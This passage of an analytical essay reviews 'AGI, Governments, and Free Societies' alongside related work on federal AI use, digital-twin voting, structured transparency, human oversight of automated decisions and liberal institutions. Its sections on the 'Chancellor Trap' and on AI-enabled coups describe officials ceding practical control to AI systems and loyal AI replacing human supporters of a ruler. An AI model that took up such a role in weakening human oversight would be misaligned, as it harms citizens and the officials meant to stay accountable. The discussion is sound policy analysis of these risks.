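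Some of the growth probably comes from clearer reporting rules, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Five large agencies account for over half of the AI uses. Among fully deployed systems whose developer is known, contractors built or helped build 72%, so private companies have some power to design how agencies work. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security listed 256 uses for law enforcement, and the health and veterans' departments listed 255 for medical services.

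Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", which requires them to report on safeguards such as testing, monitoring and ways to appeal. They left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in deployment. The agencies may have taken precautions without reporting them, but the public can't check whether they did.

The classification has also narrowed. The Biden administration applied its stricter category to AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, while the Trump administration applies the high-impact label only where AI is "the principal basis" for one. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their stricter status between 2024 and 2025, including some that help triage threats at FBI field offices or support investigations. Agencies justified more than half of these changes by saying the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Yet software that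 ranks threats can affect which ones an agent investigates, even when the agent makes the final decision.

### "The Chancellor Trap"

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that officials could lose control to AI in this way. They would keep the formal right to decide, but the systems that select their evidence and draft their options would gain the practical power. Niu takes the pattern from imperial China, where emperors couldn't read every report and depended on others to read them. Under the Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who had started as messengers came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. An official today might receive a ranked list of cases with a polished decision drafted for each. Approving a draft takes much less time than rebuilding the case from the files, so a busy official will usually approve it.

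The article's most persuasive modern example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system issued debt notices to welfare recipients. The debts counted as correct unless recipients could disprove them, which poor people found almost impossible. Niu argues that this insulated the cabinet from the policy's effects until the injustice was large enough to force a public inquiry.

Niu also tests whether governments with more digital services have fewer publicly recorded AI failures, using 80 observations from ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. In the main estimate, when a country's score on a 0-to-1 UN index of online public services rises by 0.1, the chance that the AI Incident Database records any failure there in the following year falls by about 10 percentage points. This result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A second method reaches the usual 5%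 level but can use only six of the countries. Niu finds no clear link between digital services and the number of incidents per person.

This is weak evidence for the theory. The index measures online services for the public, not how much officials rely on AI, and the database isn't limited to failures by governments. Fewer recorded failures could also mean fewer failures happened. Niu fairly describes the test as a "plausibility probe".

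The argument still matters for the corridor because people can organise only against failures they know about. A state that hid its mistakes could grow stronger without provoking the resistance that Acemoglu and Robinson predict in their account of the Red Queen effect.

### Voting by digital twin

Bullock and colleagues think AGI could also give citizens more say over what governments do. Their main idea is the "digital twin", an AI model of one citizen's preferences that could answer consultations or vote on that person's behalf. They suggest that if your twin represented your interests accurately in 99% of cases, it would be reasonable to let it act for you when you lacked the time or knowledge. AGI might also draft and rank policy proposals, leaving elected representatives to oversee the system rather than speak for voters.

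"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" cites two studies of how well this might work. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made on a website during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Each choice was between two policies from the main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on half the volunteers, using their choices and personal details such as age, education and political leaning. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of details.

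The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and graduates better than non-graduates. In this test, they inferred each person's views from other people's choices, so they weren't really twins. Gudiño and colleagues write that language models aren't ready for full use in such a system. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same data and the same six models, so it doesn't show whether current models would do better.

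Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, gave language models profiles of real voters and compared the models' ballots with the real ones. On average, the ballots matched 84.5% of the time in US national elections, where voters chose between two options. They matched only 5.7% of the time in Aarau, a Swiss town where residents voted on how to divide a public budget among many projects. The winning projects matched much better, at about 70%, under proportional rules such as "equal shares", which gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support.

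Bullock and colleagues link this benefit of proportional rules to simple ballots, such as a choice between two presidential candidates. But Majumdar and colleagues tested those rules on the city budget and counted the US elections by majority. The rules also explain much of the 70% figure. Cheap projects need little support to win under equal shares, so they tend to win no matter who votes. Even with 80% of Aarau's voters missing, 84% of the winning projects stayed the same. An outcome that stable is weak evidence that the AI voters reflected what people wanted.

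Bullock and colleagues raise three objections of their own, about alignment, accuracy and dignity. A twin might not do what its owner wants, which would open the vote to manipulation. It might also miss things about people that nobody can measure. And people who let a proxy make their political choices may lose the chance to take a meaningful part in democracy.

Even 99% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose 50.5% of citizens support a proposal and 1% of the twins vote wrongly. If the errors are random, they almost cancel out and the proposal still passes. But if every error turns a yes vote into a no, support falls to 49.5% and the proposal fails. Twins built on the same model could easily err in the same direction.

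The dignity objection would apply even if the twins were perfect, and it matters most for the corridor, which depends on people acting together. A government could learn exactly what people want from a million twins, but the twins would not give anyone the means to insist on it. They would also be useful to a despotic state, because a model that can predict how you would vote might also predict whether you would join a protest.

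## The proposals for staying in the corridor, and how the paper was received

"AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" ends with proposals for keeping free countries in the corridor. Several rely on tools described earlier in the paper. Bullock and colleagues link only some of the proposals to one of the two failures, so most of the pairings here are inferences.

| Proposal | What it involves | Failure it guards against | How it could backfire |
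|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Tools that let people use or check data without seeing all of it | Despotic | Officials see less tax evasion and crime |
| "Authorized privacy piercing" | A way to override that privacy in defined circumstances | Absent | A government could keep widening the circumstances |
| Identity verification | Digital identities that distinguish real people from deepfakes and AI agents | Absent | Constant checks could track everyone |
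| Explainable AI | Tools that show people why a system made a decision | Despotic | Agencies might wait years for explanations nobody can yet give |
| Mixed human and AI agencies | AI does much of the work, and officials supply judgement and oversight | Both | Too much review slows the state, and too little leaves nobody to refuse a bad order |
| Rules for private users of AGI | New standards, updated antitrust law and perhaps limits on access to some tools | Absent | A government could use the rules to punish its critics |
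| Large-scale deliberation | Platforms that gather the views of millions, perhaps through digital twins | Despotic | Constant demands could paralyse agencies |
| Anticipatory governance | Scenarios, stress tests and local trials | Both | Governments could also rehearse ways to control people |

### How structured transparency works

The paper's most developed tool is "structured transparency", which Bullock and colleagues take from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). Its aim is to let information be used only for an agreed purpose.

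That is hard because anyone who receives information can copy it and use it again. Information also comes in bundles. A bartender who checks your driver's licence sees everything on the card, but only needs to know whether you're old enough to drink. You could appoint an overseer to prevent misuse, but the overseer would then see everything and need oversight too.

Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts, which they compare to precautions for sending a letter. Suppose a benefits agency needs to know whether a claimant earned less than $30,000 last year:

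1. **Input verification.** The employer digitally signs the pay record, so the agency can trust it. On a letter, this is the signature.
2. **Input privacy.** Software checks the record in encrypted form, so whoever runs the check never sees the salary. This is the envelope.
3. **Output privacy.** The agency gets only a yes or a no, and can't work out the salary from it. This is like leaving sensitive details out of the letter.
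4. **Output verification.** A cryptographic proof shows that the software ran the agreed test correctly. This is the wax seal.
5. **Flow governance.** Nobody can change the test alone. The agency, a court and a claimants' group might each hold part of the key. This is a safe with a combination lock.

The fifth part protects the third. If the agency could ask unlimited questions, it could halve the range of possible salaries with each one. Starting from a range of $0 to $102,400, ten questions would find the salary to within $100.

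Bullock and colleagues overstate this work when they write that it "demonstrates" practical methods, including control over how people use data after sharing it. Trask and colleagues offer a framework with illustrations, and write that the copying problem can never truly be solved. In the example, nothing technical stops the agency from passing on the yes or no. Trask and colleagues also noted in 2020 that the field lacked general-purpose software, and that one of the main methods of computing on encrypted data needed heavy computation even for simple tasks. Running an AGI on encrypted data, as Bullock and colleagues imagine, would be far harder than checking a salary.

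### Stronger privacy and a weaker state

The benefits agency in the example learns less than it would by reading the pay record, so stronger privacy also makes society less legible. Investigators often find fraud by noticing something they weren't looking for, and they couldn't do that with a system that answers only agreed questions. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some privacy tools could reduce accountability and, without other safeguards, make money laundering easier.

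The same tools could strengthen a weak state. A regulator could test a company's accounts for signs of fraud without seeing its trade secrets, which would remove one of the company's reasons for refusing. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests using similar tools for outside scrutiny and auditing of AI. That would help governments supervise companies that might otherwise become more powerful than the state.

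Privacy tools don't necessarily protect people from a despotic state either. One of Trask and colleagues' examples of structured transparency is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what else is in it. A government could use the same approach to detect dissent, with software that searches everyone's encrypted messages for plans to protest and reports only the matches. Most people's messages would stay private, but the organisers would still go to prison. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" for this kind of reason.

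"Authorized privacy piercing" is meant to preserve legitimate investigations. Bullock and colleagues would allow it only in "specific, well-defined circumstances", but they don't say what those circumstances are or who would authorise it. One option is to split the decryption key among five bodies and require three to agree. This works only while the government can't appoint the heads of three of them. Criminals could also avoid the system by using encryption without such a key, so the state could pierce only the privacy of law-abiding people.

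Identity verification has a similar problem. Bullock and colleagues suggest continuous, passive checks based partly on people's bodies and behaviour, but warn that these could become oppressive. They also mention "identity escrow", which would let people reveal only the part of their identity that a situation requires. This is much safer for the corridor, because a website can confirm that a user is a real adult without anyone tracking them continuously.

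### Community Notes as a model for government

Bullock and colleagues hope AGI could help millions of citizens deliberate about policy. Their working example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users add corrections or context to posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if enough raters find it helpful, and its algorithm favours notes that people with opposing views agree on. The paper says the algorithm infers people's politics from their profiles, but the algorithm infers their viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes.

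Suppose one note gets 100 supporters from one political camp and none from the other, while a second note gets 30 from each. The second note does better despite having fewer supporters. This makes it harder for an organised group to take over, but a true note can fail because one camp dislikes it.

X publishes the algorithm, so this is the only proposal that comes with an exact rule. But the rule suits notes better than laws, because X can leave a post without a note when the two camps can't agree on one, while a government has to spend money on something even when they can't agree on a budget. X also owns the system and can change it. Publishing the code helps outsiders notice a change but doesn't give them the power to stop it.

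### When a person has to decide

Bullock and colleagues want mixed agencies that combine AGI's computing power with human judgement, but they don't specify which decisions need a person. Bullock is a little more specific in a summary for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group. He suggests that AI systems explain their recommendations to an official "who must formally approve high-stakes outcomes". He doesn't define "high-stakes", but much depends on the definition, as the narrowing of the US government's "high-impact" label shows.

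Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) take a firmer position in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, arguing that governments can't legitimately delegate some decisions to AI, however capable it becomes. This "non-delegable core" covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a person must take part in making each of these decisions, and that supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards isn't enough.

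They argue that legitimate authority needs someone who can bear responsibility and whom others can overrule, punish or remove, regardless of whether people make better decisions than AI. Having a second AI system check the first doesn't help, because nobody can hold the second one responsible either. Their argument would therefore still apply after AGI arrives, whereas Bullock and colleagues treat AGI's superior performance as a reason to automate most government tasks by default.

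Engin and colleagues also explain why Bullock's formal approval might fail. As a system improves, officials have less reason to question it and more pressure to defer to it. An official without the time or authority to disagree is not a real check on it. Staffing is a rough test of whether officials have that time. An agency that decides a million claims a year, with officials who each work 1,700 hours, would need about 300 of them if they spent 30 minutes on each claim, but only about ten if they spent one minute approving the AI's answer. The larger group would cost much more but be much harder for a minister to control.

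The core's boundaries are unclear, though. A speeding fine is a use of coercive power, so the principle seems to require a person to decide every fine. Engin and colleagues consider the objection that people have already decided such cases by writing the rules. They answer that people who write a rule can't have decided cases they didn't foresee. That answer is good for child protection but weak for a car that a camera caught doing 50 in a 30 zone. They leave the boundaries in particular fields to later work.

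They add a useful requirement that someone continuously monitor the overall pattern of decisions, with the power to correct it, to catch harm that no single decision reveals. Such monitoring could help in cases like the US tax audits that fell heavily on Black single mothers, where each audit might look reasonable on its own.

### Who would have to act

The closing proposals in "AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" are addressed to "governments" and "policymakers" in general. They don't name an agency or include a draft rule or a threshold for action, so a reader couldn't tell in five years whether a government had followed them.

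Bullock's summary for ARI goes further and calls for governments to require privacy-enhancing technologies. Bullock also proposes that every level of government, "from city councils to Congress", run exercises on how it would govern if advanced AI were everywhere. A city could start these exercises next month, but the summary doesn't cover what should happen if one goes badly.

The proposals also do more to prevent a despotic state than a hollow one. In the closing part of the paper, only one sentence directly addresses private actors' growing use of AGI, and it mentions standards and antitrust law. Mixed agencies would make the state more capable, but Bullock and colleagues don't explain how slow-moving agencies would make the change, and they give no plan for hiring, budgets or buying AI. Engin and colleagues argue that governments first lose control in procurement, because an agency that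 can't test a supplier's claims has already lost the ability to govern with the system it buys.

Estonia's "government-as-API" could help fill this gap. Hammond discusses it as a model for the AGI era in an interview with Forethought, where he also returns to the danger of AI overwhelming courts and regulators. An API is a standard way for one piece of software to use another, so a citizen's AI agent could, for example, file a form directly with an agency's computers. Estonians can also see which agencies have looked at their data. A system like this could make the state both more capable and easier for citizens to check.

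Hammond is also blunter about surveillance than the joint paper. In a June 2025 interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, he said that "some kind of surveillance state probably is going to be inevitable". He added that he wasn't calling this good or bad, and that the question was how to limit and govern it. His view is consistent with the paper. Bullock and colleagues want privacy tools to protect people amid "increasingly pervasive state monitoring", but neither the paper nor the interview explains how to stop the monitoring itself.

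His main recommendation to the Center for Humane Technology was that the United States and its allies keep their lead in AI and export their technology, including surveillance tools with built-in protections for privacy and civil liberties. Those protections would last only if the buyer couldn't remove them. But if the exporter controlled the protections, a foreign company or government would have power over the buyer's police, which few states would accept.

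### A quiet reception

The paper has attracted little public debate. Hammond's think tank reposted it, and an outside reader praised it in a Substack essay. There seems to be no sustained published criticism of it.

The closest parallel is the work of Engin and colleagues, who also warn of two failures. They call one "technocratic leviathan", meaning highly automated government with central control and little transparency. The other is "platform sovereignty", in which technology companies take over governing without democratic control. They don't cite Bullock, Hammond and Krier's paper, so the resemblance isn't evidence of influence. "Platform sovereignty" is more precise than "absent Leviathan" because it specifies who would govern in the state's place.

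### The case that liberal institutions will correct themselves

The strongest opposing argument comes from *Liberalism Forever*, by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston. They argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions even for a distant future with advanced AI and space colonies. They think people who see only a narrow path to a good future underrate how well these institutions correct mistakes.

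They respond to philosophers and AI researchers who worry about the very long term. They cite neither "AGI, Governments, and Free Societies" nor *The Narrow Corridor*, but their arguments are relevant to both.

Goldstein and Salib's main analogy is to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and concentrated power, and predicted a crisis. They argue that he was wrong because he overlooked how institutions would respond. Democracies built welfare states, for instance, and broke up Standard Oil. Nobody could have predicted the details of these responses, so they think our inability to say how democracies will handle AGI is weak evidence that democracies will fail.

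They also explain why democratic leaders serve the public. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on staying in power. If the ruler needs the support of only 1,000 generals and officials, each can have $100,000. If the ruler needs 10 million voters, each can have only $10, and a new hospital or road would probably win more support. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why this incentive would weaken in the far future.

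The best reply available to Bullock, Hammond and Krier is that AGI could weaken the incentive that is supposed to keep leaders responsive. If loyal AI systems replaced the generals and officials, as in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a ruler would need hardly any human supporters. Goldstein and Salib discussed this problem themselves in a July 2026 interview with Forethought, as a reason why AGI could make autocracy more competitive.

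Elites accept democracy partly because they fear revolt, and a promise to share wealth is more believable when voters can enforce it. Better surveillance could remove the fear of revolt, but Goldstein and Salib also argue that new technology might give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, so leaders could have more to fear. However, a country where any citizen can threaten the government with a devastating weapon is close to the absent Leviathan, so this protection against despotism pushes the country towards the other side of the corridor.

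They are also sceptical that AGI could lock in one set of values forever, since that would seem to require an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and none has ever existed. This objection doesn't answer the corridor argument, because a despotic government only has to dominate its own people, as many have done.

Goldstein and Salib are more persuasive about taxes, and their point also applies to the "intelligence curse" comparison with oil states. They note that in a typical Gulf oil state, the government owns the oil. If private citizens owned the AI systems, the government would still depend on those citizens for taxes. And if one company owned nearly everything, a democratic majority could vote to tax it heavily or take it over. This is a good answer as long as elections still decide who governs.

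The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Goldstein and Salib say that their argument isn't a case for complacency and that liberal institutions may need radical updating. They suggest, for example, limiting AI systems' share of the vote, because otherwise anyone who could afford enough computers might buy an election. Bullock, Hammond and Krier want to preserve courts, elections and markets.

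They differ mainly over how much to rely on correcting mistakes afterward. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, because they can see when things are going badly and remove the government. But the corrections to industrial capitalism took generations, and Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that he expects the AI transition to be similar in scale but much faster. If a government can build a system for finding and silencing its opponents in two years, and elections come every four, voters may not get a fair chance to correct the mistake.
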